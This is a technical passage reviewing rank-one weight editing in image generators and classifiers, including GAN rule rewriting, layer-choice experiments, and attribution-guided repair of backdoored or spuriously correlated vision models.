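1. **Copy.** The user brushes over an object in one generated image, such as a rider's helmet. The program shrinks the marked region to the grid of the chosen layer and stores the layer's output features there as the new values.
2. **Paste.** The user places the helmet on a horse's head in another image. The features that enter the layer at that spot are the keys that should produce the new values.
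3. **Context.** The user marks the heads of a few other horses. From the keys at these places, the program computes the row vector that determines how widely the change applies.

For the third step, the program first rescales the features so that common directions of variation no longer dominate. It then keeps the direction in which the marked keys differ most from the model's ordinary keys, or several directions for a higher-rank edit. The update takes about eight seconds on one graphics card. Afterward, the generator puts hats on horses in many poses, although neither the training photographs nor the original generator's images had any.

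Using several context examples helps an edit generalize. When Bau and colleagues replaced domes with trees, a row vector based on a single image changed 39.72 percent of the dome pixels, while one based on several images changed 48.65 percent. Changes outside the domes were the same.

### Domes, spires and smiles

Bau and colleagues compared their method with two less restricted ones, training all the weights of a single layer and fine-tuning the whole model. They tested three edits. Two replaced domes in a church generator, one with pointed spires and the other with trees, and the third put open-mouthed smiles on faces in a face generator.

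They scored 10,000 generated images for each edit. They used a segmentation model to count the dome pixels that had changed to the target category in the churches, and a classifier to count smiles in the faces. To measure side effects, they masked the domes or mouths and computed LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features of a pretrained network, where 0 means no difference.

| Edit and measure | Low-rank update of one layer | All weights of one layer | All weights of the model |
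|---|---|---|---|
| Dome to spire: dome pixels changed | 92.03% | 80.69% | 41.16% |
| Dome to spire: change outside domes | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Dome to tree: dome pixels changed | 48.65% | 41.32% | 10.16% |
| Dome to tree: change outside domes | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Smile: smiling faces (78.37% before) | 84.37% | 90.94% | 85.78% |
| Smile: change outside the mouth | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The tree edit used a rank-one update, and the spire edit used rank ten. On both dome edits, the low-rank update changed more of the domes and less of everything else, so it is the better choice however much side effects matter. The choice is less clear for the smile edit, where training all the weights of one layer added about twice as many smiles but caused much larger changes elsewhere. A user who wanted as many smiles as possible could prefer training the whole layer, although human raters found its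 faces more realistic than those of the low-rank edit in only 6.8 percent of comparisons.

The figure for spires is somewhat generous, because a dome pixel counted as a success if the segmentation model relabeled it "building". A plain roof would have scored as well as a spire. Raters also judged the unedited churches more realistic than the edited ones in 63.8 percent of comparisons.

These results give more evidence about the form of the update than about the choice of layer. The low-rank update differs from training a single layer mainly in restricting the direction of the change, and for spires that restriction cut the side effects from 0.29 to 0.02. The comparison with fine-tuning is less controlled, because fine-tuning changed more layers and also targeted finished images instead of features, and Bau and colleagues report only one learning rate for it.

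Bau and colleagues also used a rank-one update to remove watermark text from generated images of churches. A rank-ten edit removed trees in front of buildings, but the generator could still draw trees beside them. A rank-three edit removed most glasses from faces but left the side arms on some and did not remove the distortion caused by the lenses.

### Reversing a rule about light

Generators also learn relations between distant objects. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes how Progressive GAN, which predates StyleGAN2, starts training with tiny images and gains layers as the resolution rises. In a version trained on kitchens, adding a window to a wall also brightens the reflections on a shiny table. Bau and colleagues reversed this rule with a rank-one change to one layer.

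The experiment used 15 generated kitchens, each with and without bright windows, made by switching the units for windows on and off. A user marked the places far from the windows where the reflected light differed. Training then changed the layer's weights until the marked places were dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. After every ten steps, the program reduced the change to the weights to the closest rank-one matrix. In the edited model, adding windows dimmed the reflections.

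The only evidence is example images, with no measure of how often the reversal worked or what else changed. The row vector in this edit came from training, not from C⁻¹k*, so the side-effect formula above does not guarantee that the edit left other keys unaffected.

The edit suggests a constraint on depth. Each update acts on one location and its immediate neighbours, but here the window and the table are far apart. Either the features at the table must already contain information about the window when they enter the layer, or enough layers must follow to carry the altered signal across the image. Neither condition would probably hold for a layer close to the output if its features describe only local texture.

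### How Bau and colleagues chose their layers

The appendices give the layer for each edit:

| Edit | Generator | Edited layer | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dome to spire, dome to tree | StyleGAN2, churches, 14 convolutional layers | 7th | No edit-specific comparison |
| Smile | StyleGAN2, faces, 17 convolutional layers | 9th | No edit-specific comparison |
| Windows and reflections | Progressive GAN, kitchens, 15 convolutional layers | 6th | Lowest training loss of all layers |

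Bau and colleagues did not systematically compare edit results across layers. They came closest with the reflections, where they optimized the edit at every layer. But they chose the layer that best fit the 15 training pairs, and they did not publish the other layers' losses or a test on new kitchens. The layer that fits the examples best may not generalize best or cause the fewest side effects.

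They tested which layers behave like a memory. The key-value view assumes that a patch of features produces the same content whatever surrounds it, so they rendered patches of features in isolation and compared them with patches of the same size cut from complete images. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. By this test, the most suitable feature maps were the 6th to 11th in StyleGAN2 and the 4th and later in Progressive GAN.

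All three edited layers lie within these ranges. In StyleGAN2 the first feature map is a fixed input, so the 7th convolutional layer takes the 7th map and produces the 8th. The test can rule out layers where neighbouring features are too dependent on each other, but its result for a layer is the same whether the concept being edited is a dome or a smile. A layer that passes may still have nearly identical keys for two concepts.

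### Later tests of layer choice

Wang, Bau and Zhu (2022), in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN*, went further by using held-out edits to choose layers. They wanted to change shapes, for example to give every cat a rabbit's face. A user dragged control points to warp ten generated images, and the researchers then trained StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, to reproduce the warped versions. Their update also had low rank, usually 50, but they learned both its row and column vectors through training, without C⁻¹.

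For cats, horses and houses alike, the second convolutional layer worked best for coarse changes of shape and the ninth for changes to parts. Their appendix lists the layer for each edit, apparently counting from zero. Counted from one, the layers are:

| Change | Layer |
|---|---|
| Cat face to rabbit face, raised ground in front of houses | 2nd |
| Cat ears, eyes and noses, horse backs and legs, roofs | 9th |
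| Elf ears and arched eyebrows on human faces | 6th and 7th |
| Colours of cat eyes, cat noses, horse fur and sky | 14th and 15th |

The order matches that of features in a generator, with overall shape near the input and colour near the output. There is also reason not to look for one best layer per model, since the best layer in the same cat generator was the 2nd, 9th or 14th depending on the edit. However, Wang and colleagues report only which layers were best, not how much worse the others were, so the second-best layer may have been nearly as good. They held out only five examples per edit for validation and testing together, and they judged the colour edits by eye.

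Their results also weaken the case for editing a single layer. To stop the model from memorizing the ten examples, they redrew each one with random colours and textures, keeping its shape so that the same warp still applied. Without this step, training one layer generally gave new images closer to the intended warp than training all the weights. For houses, the LPIPS distance from the intended result was 0.41 for one layer and 0.50 for all weights. With the random textures, training all the weights was slightly better for cats and houses (0.28 against 0.30, and 0.36 against 0.37) and clearly better for horses (0.25 against 0.31). Changes outside the warped parts were about equal. Restricting an edit to one layer may therefore help mainly because it limits overfitting, which more varied examples can also do. A small update still saves space, taking 0.6 megabytes at rank 50 compared with about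 60 for a full set of weights.

The method from 2020 failed on these warps. On cats, its outlines were nearly twice as far from the intended ones as the new method's, at both rank 1 and rank 50. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the 2020 method's training objective, which suits copying and pasting, so the failure doesn't show that it edited the wrong layer.

Wang and colleagues also found a limit to how specific their edits could be. When the examples warped only a cat's left ear, the edited model could not reproduce the change. When they hid the right half of every training image, the model warped both ears. They suspected that the generator is inherently biased toward symmetry. The left and right ears may have such similar keys at the edited layer that any change to one also changes the other. If so, editing another layer might separate them, but they did not report testing this.

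Other studies varied the depth of fine-tuning. *HyperNST*, a paper on restyling portraits, describes a 25-layer StyleGAN2 in which training changed only the layers from a chosen starting point onwards (*HyperNST* (2022)). Starting at an early layer gave strong style but damaged the structure of the face, while starting at a late one changed little except colour. Starting at layer 13 gave a good balance. But an earlier start also trains more layers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which layers change from the effect of how many change.

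In *StyleGAN-NADA*, Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) used a text prompt to choose which layers of StyleGAN2 to train. StyleGAN2 accepts a separate style code at each layer. At every training step, they adjusted these codes to bring the image closer to a prompt such as "cat", then trained only the layers whose codes had changed most. In their example images, this worked better than training every layer or choosing layers by hand, but they reported no scores for that comparison.

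Researchers who steer StyleGAN usually pick layers by experience. *GANSpace* (2020) applies a steering direction to a chosen range of layers and finds that ranges nearer the output affect lower-level style. *Everything is There in Latent Space* (2022) recommends layers 0 to 4 for the pose of a face, 5 and 6 for a smile, and 7 to 18 for lighting. Bau and colleagues had rewritten the smile at a somewhat later layer, the ninth convolutional one. The two choices don't necessarily conflict, because a steering code and a layer's weights affect the image in different ways.

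*Inject Where It Matters* (2026) studies layer choice in rectified-flow models, a different type of generator that turns noise into an image along a nearly straight path. Its method learns at which layers to control features when such a model edits an image. One version was trained to preserve the original image and another to match the text prompt. The two versions selected entirely different layers, whether they were allowed three, six or nine. With nine layers, the version trained to match the prompt raised the prompt-matching score from 26.05 to 26.56, but it also increased the LPIPS distance from 0.42 to 0.48.

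## Rewriting a rule in one layer of a classifier

In 2021, Santurkar and colleagues adapted the rewriting method from image generators to classifiers. They could count the mistakes an edit fixed without using human raters, because a classifier's test images have known labels. This made it practical to compare the same edits at different depths, which the work on generators had not done systematically. Their findings come from VGG16 and several ResNets, which predate vision transformers.

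### A key from one image and a value from another

Suppose a classifier recognizes cars partly by their wheels and fails when the wheels are wooden. The editor takes a photograph of an ordinary car and makes a copy in which the wheels have a wooden texture. The two images match everywhere else, and the wheels are in the same positions in both. To edit a chosen layer, the editor then follows four steps:

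1. Run the altered copy through the network and stop just before the chosen layer. The features at the wheels are the keys k*, which represent a wooden wheel.
2. Run the original photograph through the chosen layer as well. Its outputs at the wheels are the values v*, which represent an ordinary wheel.
3. Compute the row vector C⁻¹k* as in the generator, taking the feature statistics C from the keys that ordinary images produce at this layer.
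4. Train the column vector Λ until the layer's output for k* is close to v*.

Santurkar and colleagues treat a convolution, the normalization after it and the ReLU as one layer, but change only the convolution's weights.

These steps don't use the label "car". If the edit succeeds, later layers receive roughly the features of an ordinary wheel, so the correction should also help with wooden wheels on a tractor or cart. It could also affect a wooden fence if the fence's key at the edited layer resembles a wooden wheel's.

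Santurkar and colleagues computed C from the whole test set, which they also used to measure ordinary accuracy. The update therefore protects the keys of the same images they used to check for side effects, so it might do slightly more damage on new photographs.

### Where to edit a ResNet

A ResNet's skip connections let features of snow bypass the layers inside a block. Suppose a feature that measures snow is 5 at the block's input for a snowy road and 0 for asphalt. If the layers inside the block add 1 in both cases, the block's output is 6 for snow and 1 for asphalt.

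An editor could rewrite a layer inside the block so that it gives the same output for snow as for asphalt. In this example, that would change nothing, because the layers inside the block already add the same amount for both. The skip connection would still carry the 5.

This is why Santurkar and colleagues edited only the convolution just before the skip connection rejoins. In the example, this convolution must learn to output −4 for snow, so that 5 − 4 = 1. It can output a negative number because a ResNet sets negative values to zero only after the addition. An earlier layer in the block couldn't cancel the 5 as directly, because later layers in the block would transform its output first. Once the sum is right, the skip connections of later blocks carry the corrected features forward.

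This rule leaves fewer layers to choose from. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and ResNet-50 has 16, so there are at most that many candidates. Santurkar and colleagues usually considered three in each network. Brown and colleagues later followed the rule when they edited ResNets.

### Vehicles on snow

The snow edit, made in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, took its key from the image of a police van on a snowy road and its value from the original photograph. Santurkar and colleagues tested the edit on about 130 Flickr photographs of racing cars, army tanks, fire trucks, car wheels, traffic lights, school buses and motor scooters in snow. Errors fell, which was evidence that the new rule carried over to other classes, since the exemplar came from none of these.

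The net loss of three correct predictions on the 246 ImageNet images with snow lowered accuracy there from 92.27 to 91.05 percent.

The snow photographs do not show that the last layer was the best place for the edit. There were too few to set some aside for tuning, so Santurkar and colleagues chose the layer and training settings using their larger tests on artificially repainted images. They report that tuning on the real photographs would have given similar results, but they give no figures for other layers.

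### The "iPod" label

CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. Written words in the image can mislead it. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP name what was written on the label instead of the object.

Santurkar and colleagues reproduced this attack with smartphone photographs of six household objects. They photographed each object plain, with a blank piece of paper attached, and with "iPod" written on the paper. A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder classified the objects correctly with the blank paper but consistently misclassified them with the written label, so the errors came from the writing, not the paper.

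They edited the last layer using one exemplar from the class "teapot" and compared the rewrite with two kinds of fine-tuning. Local fine-tuning trains all the weights of the chosen layer's convolution. Global fine-tuning trains that layer and everything after it. Both train the model to give the correct label for the altered image. The predictions for the labelled objects after each intervention were:

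| Object with "iPod" label | Rewrite | Local fine-tuning | Global fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | Teapot | Teapot | Teapot |
| Mug | Mug | iPod | Mug |
| Flower pot | Flower pot | Flower pot | Flower pot |
| Toilet paper | Toilet paper | iPod | Toilet paper |
| Vase | Vase | iPod | Teapot |
| Wine bottle | Wine bottle | Wine bottle | Wine bottle |

Local fine-tuning left three of the six objects misclassified. Global fine-tuning corrected five, but it classified the vase as a teapot, the class used in training, and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures of iPods. The rewrite corrected all six without substantially reducing that accuracy.

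This test used one photograph of each object and only one written word, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. The rewrite targets the key for one particular piece of writing, and the photographs do not show whether the edited model would also ignore a label reading "pizza".

### The comparison of layers in VGG16

Santurkar and colleagues compared layers on a larger set of artificial edits. They repainted concepts such as grass, roads and walls in ImageNet photographs with snow or graffiti, and used 10 exemplars for each edit. They made each edit at different layers of one VGG16 and counted the share of errors corrected, again allowing accuracy to drop by at most 0.25 points.

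They tested each edit on the edited class and on other classes with the same concept, using both familiar and new textures. The results changed with depth as follows:

| Test images | Rewriting a deeper layer | Fine-tuning a deeper single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited class | Corrected steadily more errors | Generally corrected more errors, with the second-to-last convolutional layer best overall |
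| Other classes with the same concept | Corrected steadily more errors | Tended to make results worse |

The best layer therefore depends on both the method and the goal. Someone who fine-tunes and tests the edit only on police vans would favour a late layer, and might not notice that the edit improves the classification of fire trucks less, or makes it worse. With rewriting, they would choose a late layer whichever class they tested.

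The rewrite transferred only partly to other classes, even at the best layer. The scale on the plots for those classes ends at about 20 percent of errors corrected, so most of their errors remained. The scale for the edited class ends at 50 to 60 percent.

Santurkar and colleagues published this comparison only as averaged curves, which run from about the third convolutional layer to the thirteenth and last. In their other VGG experiments, they usually left out the layers before the ninth, after both methods had done worse there in initial trials. Leaving out those layers may have put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, since it helped other classes least at late layers. But its results at earlier layers may also have been poor, though less so.

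### Rules and labels

The most likely reason for the contrast is that the two methods train the layer towards different targets. Rewriting specifies which features the layer should output for snowy road, whatever vehicle is on it. Fine-tuning specifies only that the model should predict "police van", so the weights can change in any way that produces that prediction, including by making snow itself evidence for a police van.

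An invented classifier shows the difference. It computes three scores from the features in an image, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

police van = 3 × van shape + road − 2 × snow

fire truck = 3 × truck shape + road − 2 × snow

snowplough = 2 × snow

A police van on snow scores 1 as a police van and 2 as a snowplough, so the model misclassifies it as a snowplough, as it does a fire truck on snow. A rewrite that turns the snow feature into road raises the correct score to 4 for both vehicles and lowers the snowplough score to 0. Training on the label "police van" might instead add 6 × snow to the police van score. The van on snow would then score 7 and be classified correctly, but a fire truck on snow would score 4 as a police van and 1 as a fire truck.

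The rewrite also has a drawback. This classifier recognises a real snowplough only by the snow, and the rewrite removes that evidence.

Depth would matter for fine-tuning because the last convolutional layer is close to the class scores, so a change there can tie snow to one class fairly directly. A change in an earlier layer has to pass through more layers that serve many classes, which makes such a shortcut harder to learn. Rewriting should instead work better in deeper layers, as long as the features of snow become more distinct from those of other things and still correspond to a location in the image.

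The vase that became a teapot fits this account. Another example fits it less well. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced grass with snow, using photographs of English springer spaniels as exemplars, they sorted the test images by what each edit had done to them:

| Effect on the test images | Rewrite | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 32.89% | 3.12% |
| Caused a new error | 7.24% | 11.25% |
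| No change | 59.87% | 85.63% |

The rewrite corrected far more images than it broke, while fine-tuning did net harm. In the two new errors shown for fine-tuning, the model labeled an English foxhound as a Walker hound and a croquet ball as a maraca. Neither was mislabeled as an English springer, the edited class, so fine-tuning may have damaged features more broadly instead of simply tying snow to that class.

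There is also a second difference between the methods. Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer of VGG16 changes about 2.4 million weights, while a rank-one update trains only the few thousand numbers in its column vector. Fine-tuning therefore has far more freedom to fit the exemplars in a way that doesn't carry over. The experiments covered three of the four possible combinations of target and freedom:

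| Training target | Rank-one update | All weights of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's output for the original image | Helped the edited class and others | Helped both clearly less |
| The correct label | Not tested | Helped mainly the edited class |

The number of trainable weights matters even when the target stays the same, so some of fine-tuning's poor transfer is probably due to overfitting. Training a rank-one update on labels, at each layer in turn, would show how much. If its results for other classes also got worse with depth, the target would explain the poor transfer better than overfitting does.

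### How far the layer comparison reaches

The comparison supports starting with the last convolutional layer when rewriting textures in VGG16. The curve for rewriting was still rising at that layer, the last one tested, whereas it would have fallen in the later layers if a middle layer were best.

Snow and graffiti also change only the surface of an object. An edit that depends on shape or on the relation between two objects might work better at another layer, as might an edit to a colour, which early layers represent well.

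Santurkar and colleagues kept a concept only if repainting it hurt at least three classes, if it occurred in at least 20 percent of each class's test images, and if accuracy on those images fell by at least 15 percent. They also left out concepts essential to the class. These choices further limit the results to context and parts on which the model relied strongly, and the results may not extend to concepts with a weak influence.

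The accuracy budget could also have affected the ranking, and early layers might do as well as later ones under a looser budget. Santurkar and colleagues varied the budget when they compared methods, but did not publish separate curves for each layer.

The evidence for rewriting over fine-tuning covers more networks than the evidence for the ranking of layers. Santurkar and colleagues compared the two methods in a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and in a VGG16 and a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. In all four networks, both methods helped the edited class, but only rewriting generally helped other classes. They published the layer comparison only for the ImageNet VGG16.

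### Rank, mask and number of exemplars

Santurkar and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. Without the rank-one restriction, rewriting corrected significantly fewer errors in both the edited class and other classes. They concluded that the restriction keeps the model from overfitting to a few exemplars. The work on generators is consistent with this, since Wang and colleagues found that training all the weights did as well as the restricted edit once they varied the colours and textures of their examples.

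Their second test concerned the mask, which marks the pixels that differ between the original and the altered image. The generator method requires only positions inside the mask to reach their target values. Santurkar and colleagues got better results when they dropped the mask and matched the layer's outputs over the whole image. They suggested that this constrains the edit, because the layer must then keep its original mapping from keys to values outside the snow.

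The depth of the edited layer may be another reason. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, each position draws on a region 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. The snow can therefore alter features well outside the painted area, although nearby pixels usually have the most influence. A mask would exclude these altered features from the correction. If this contributes to the effect, dropping the mask should help more at late layers than at early ones, but the published tests of the mask do not separate results by layer.

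More exemplars generally helped rewriting on both the edited class and other classes. They helped fine-tuning only on the edited class, and less consistently. Supplying more photographs of police vans therefore does not make fine-tuning transfer to fire trucks. Exemplars from several classes might, because snow would then no longer predict a single label, but each edit in these experiments used exemplars from one class.

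### Later tests, 2023 to 2026

Santurkar and colleagues published their code, model checkpoints and test data, so others can repeat the layer comparison. Later papers have mostly tested parts of the method or applied it to different problems.

Brown and colleagues returned to vehicles on snow in VGG16. For each edited layer, they plotted a curve of accuracy on the snow images against ImageNet accuracy. They did this both for training all the weights of one layer and for their own direct rank-one edit. They drew no conclusion about which layer was best, and neither method was the original rewrite, so the curves don't confirm the 2021 ranking.

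*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* applied the rewrite to backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small pattern to some training images and giving them a false label, so that the trained model assigns that label to any image with the pattern. The key comes from an image with the pattern and the value from the same image without it. On ImageNet, rewriting only the final layer with one clean image cut the attack's success rate from 87.24 to 3.01 percent, while fine-tuning with one clean image left it at 79.91 percent.

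This finding supports last-layer rewriting on a new kind of problem, but overall accuracy fell from 69.05 to 67.87 percent, almost five times the loss that Santurkar and colleagues allowed. In the same paper, no fixed layer was best for every repair, which counts against treating the 2021 result as a general rule.

The paper also raises a theoretical objection to the original use of rewriting. If the key for a new concept is not a weighted sum of the ordinary keys, C contains no information about part of that key, and the update may disturb existing behaviour. But C has an inverse only if the ordinary keys span the whole feature space, and then every key is a weighted sum of them. A weaker version of the objection is more plausible. If ordinary images rarely contain the features of snowy roads, C may be a poor estimate in the directions that the edit uses.

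For written labels, ablation is now an alternative to rewriting. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) estimates how much each component of a network contributes to its predictions, then ablates the components that cause an unwanted behaviour. It tested this on a CLIP model with a vision transformer, using a dataset of 180 images with several different written labels. It selected the components using artificial labels, and ablating them raised average accuracy on held-out images with real labels from 54 to 86 percent. This is broader evidence than the rewriting test, which used six photographs and the word "iPod". It doesn't directly compare the two methods, though, because the model and images were different, and the ablation could select components throughout the network, not just in one layer.

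*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edits only a single weight. It addresses spurious correlations, in which a model relies on a feature that merely tends to accompany a class. One step retrains only the last layer of a copy of the model, so that the copy treats a chosen subclass as a separate class. The paper reports that editing one weight can make a model unlearn a class with little or no harm to the others. Such an edit suits a concept that the model should disregard. The snow edit aimed instead to give snowy road the meaning of road, which requires adding a new value to the layer as well as removing the old one.

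## Predicting the layer instead of trying them all

A layer sweep takes more compute in a deeper network and has to be repeated for every new fault. It takes less compute to score each layer before editing and then edit only the layer with the highest score. Peiyu Yang, Naveed Akhtar and colleagues took this approach with the rank-one rewrite in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, published in March 2026. They also tested whether the last convolutional layer, which had worked best for rewriting in VGG16, is a good default for other faults.

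They planted most of these faults themselves. To create backdoors, they blended a half-transparent Firefox logo into 0.1 percent of the ImageNet training images and 1 percent of those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then relabelled these images as the first class in each dataset. To create spurious correlations, they added the logo to 50 or 60 percent of the images in one class and left the labels unchanged, so the network learned to treat the logo as evidence for that class.

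### Eight layers, edited one at a time

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues first edited eight layers of a ResNet-18 separately. After each edit, they measured how much false confidence the logo still produced. The best layer and the ranking of the others differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and between backdoors and spurious patches.

Their main chart shows only each layer's rank, so the second-best layer may have been nearly as good as the best. They also needed a separately trained network for each combination of dataset and fault, so some of the variation could come from differences between networks that might exist even with the same dataset and fault.

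### Turning a pair of images into a score

The score is meant to estimate how fast an edit at a given layer would begin to close the gap between the model's predictions for a clean image x and its corrupted copy x̃. For a small step of size η along the edit at layer l,

gap after the step ≈ gap before − η × G

where G is the layer's rate of improvement. Its exact value depends on the update's column vector, which the editor doesn't have before training the edit. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues therefore approximate it in four steps:

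1. Blend the corrupted image gradually into the clean one, using x̂ = x̃ + α(x − x̃) with α rising from 0 to 1.
2. Along the way, compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to each feature at the layer's output, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that feature. Multiply the average gradient by the difference between the feature's clean and corrupted values. The result is the feature's attribution, Mᵢ.
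3. Combine the layer's attributions M with the row vector of the rank-one update: M* = M(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
4. Square all the entries of M*, add them up and take the square root. This number, the Frobenius norm, is the layer's score. Edit the layer with the largest score.

The first two steps make up integrated gradients, a method researchers often use to find the pixels that most influenced a prediction. They usually start from a neutral image, such as a black one. Starting from the corrupted image instead limits the attributions to the effect of removing the logo.

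Layers have different numbers of features, so their attributions need a common scale. Integrated gradients provide one through completeness, the property that attributions add up to the total change in the prediction. If removing the logo raises the probability of the correct class from 0.1 to 0.9, each layer's attributions should add up to 0.8.

These totals are equal, so they can't show which layer is best, but the norm of M can because it is larger when a few features account for most of the change. If four features contribute 0.2 each, the norm is 0.4, while if 64 features contribute 0.0125 each, it is 0.1.

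### Approximations in the score

Completeness holds exactly at an inner layer only if the layer's features change in a straight line as the image does. Suppose the image is a single number x that rises from 0 to 1, the layer computes h = x², and the rest of the network computes h². The prediction rises by 1. The gradient with respect to h is 2h, or 2x², which averages 2/3 over the path, so the attribution is 2/3 instead of 1. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues also reduced the number of steps on the path to two to save time. In this example, averaging the gradients at the midpoint and the end would give an attribution of 1.25. If such errors differ between layers, they could change the ranking.

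The researchers describe the third step as a projection onto the direction of the edit, but M and C⁻¹k* are both vectors, so the Frobenius norm of their product is the length of one times the length of the other. The angle between them doesn't affect the score, so a layer isn't penalized when its attributions are unrelated to the edit's direction. The length of C⁻¹k* also depends on the scale of the features. If the features entering a layer were ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller, the network would behave the same, but the score would fall to a tenth.

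An appendix gives a different formula, M* = ZM with Z = C^(−1/2), which rescales the attributions so that common directions of variation get less weight. The two formulas can rank layers differently, so anyone reproducing the method would need to test both.

Even an exact value of G would describe only the start of an edit. The layer that improves fastest at first could stop improving early, while a slower one might eventually close the whole gap. G also doesn't estimate the damage to other images, which the researchers measure only after editing.

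### Choosing again after each round

An edit changes the network, so the layer with the highest score may be different afterwards. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues therefore put the score inside a loop:

1. Score all the layers and select the one with the highest score.
2. Train a rank-one edit there for a fixed number of rounds.
3. Measure the remaining gap between the clean and corrupted images, and the loss in overall accuracy since the start.
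4. If the loss is within the accuracy budget, keep the edit and return to the first step. If it isn't, discard the edit and return the last version of the model that met the budget.

The loop also ends when the gap is small enough, which for backdoors means 0.1 percentage points.

Re-scoring partly makes up for the first-order approximation, because each prediction only has to be accurate for the next round of editing. But the finished repair may have changed several layers, so when it beats a repair of the last layer alone, the advantage could come from choosing better layers or from editing more of them. Choosing a layer once and keeping it would separate these explanations, but Yang, Akhtar and colleagues give no results for this.

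### Last-layer and adaptive repairs of backdoors

With one clean image, the adaptive repair reduced the attack's success rate further than editing the last layer did, for both the Firefox logo and a second logo, a phoenix:

| Dataset and logo | Attack success: unrepaired | Last layer | Adaptive | Accuracy: unrepaired | Last layer | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Firefox | 99.94% | 2.57% | 1.34% | 93.67% | 92.93% | 93.65% |
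| ImageNet, Firefox | 87.24% | 3.01% | 1.61% | 69.05% | 67.87% | 66.77% |
| CIFAR-10, phoenix | 99.79% | 4.49% | 0.65% | 94.01% | 93.32% | 93.37% |
| ImageNet, phoenix | 78.24% | 15.24% | 6.15% | 68.95% | 66.06% | 66.74% |

In three of the four cases, the adaptive repair also preserved more accuracy. In the fourth, the Firefox logo on ImageNet, it reduced attack success by 1.40 points more than the last-layer repair but lost 1.10 points more accuracy, or about 550 correct predictions on 50,000 test images. Someone who cares more about ordinary accuracy might prefer the last-layer repair there. Plotting attack success against accuracy for each method would allow a fairer comparison, but the researchers plotted such curves only for the comparison with fine-tuning.

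Both repairs did well compared with other methods. P-ClArC and A-ClArC, which add modules to the network to counter an unwanted pattern, left attack success at 6 to 9 percent for the Firefox logo even with 20 clean images. The choice of method therefore mattered more here than the choice between the last layer and an adaptive one, except for the phoenix logo on ImageNet, where the attack still succeeded about one time in seven after the last-layer repair.

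Repairs were allowed to lose up to 3 points of accuracy for backdoors, 5 for skin lesions and 7 for the planted spurious patches, much more than the 0.25 points that Santurkar and colleagues allowed. Of the eight repairs in the table, only the adaptive one for the Firefox logo on CIFAR-10 would have met the 0.25-point limit. Using more clean images reduced the accuracy loss. With 20 of them, the adaptive repair of the Firefox backdoor on ImageNet lost only 0.21 points and cut attack success to 0.12 percent. There is no last-layer result with 20 images, so the advantage of choosing the layer adaptively might shrink or disappear when more clean images are available.

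The adaptive repairs also generalized to other versions of the logo. In one test, the researchers planted a backdoor that worked with the logo in several positions, then repaired the model using one image with the logo at the bottom right. The attack's success rate fell from over 99 percent to 6.36 percent with the logo there, and to between 8.95 and 9.47 percent with it in three other positions. They did not run this test with a last-layer repair, so the results don't show whether the choice of layer affects generalization.

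### Coloured patches in skin images

The skin-lesion experiment used a fault the researchers had not planted. In the ISIC collection of skin photographs, some images of benign lesions contain coloured patches. An EfficientNet-B4 classifier trained to separate benign from malignant lesions had learned to use the patches. Its accuracy was 87.5 percent on images with patches and 61.5 percent on images without them. The repairs aimed to close this 26-point gap. To make the clean images, the researchers covered the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the photograph.

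| Model | Overall accuracy | Without patches | With patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 points |
| Fine-tuned, 20 clean images | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 points |
| Last-layer repair, 10 clean images | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 points |
| Adaptive repair, 10 clean images | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 points |

The lower accuracy on images with patches is intended, since much of the original accuracy came from the patches. But the repaired model is no better at recognizing the lesions themselves, and its accuracy without patches remains near 61 percent.

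The two repairs gave similar results. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, as they would be with 200 images in each set. If so, the adaptive repair classified only two more images correctly without patches and four fewer with them. On ImageNet's planted patches, the gap was 6.25 points after the last-layer repair and 4.17 after the adaptive one. This difference is also small, since ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points.

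The researchers also tested a ResNet-34 on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 62.90 percent to 66.84 percent with a last-layer repair and to 69.18 percent with an adaptive one. Overall accuracy barely changed. These comparisons all favour the adaptive method, which is better evidence than any single result, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the score.

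Every repair needs at least one matched pair of images that differ only in the unwanted feature. The user doesn't have to mark the exact position of a feature such as a logo, because the edit applies to the whole image, but must already know which feature is causing the fault and be able to remove it from a photograph. Covering a coloured patch is easy, but it would be harder to produce a clean version of a photograph whose lighting or camera angle misleads the model.

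### How often the score picked the best layer

An appendix tests the score directly. The researchers trained 12 faulty networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ISIC, edited each candidate layer separately to find the best one, and compared it with the ranking from the score:

| Network | Networks tested | Candidate layers | Best layer ranked first | Best layer in top three | Best layer in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
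| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The highest-scoring layer was the best one in 9 of the 12 networks, while a random choice would be right in about one. The formula was therefore useful in these networks despite its theoretical problems.

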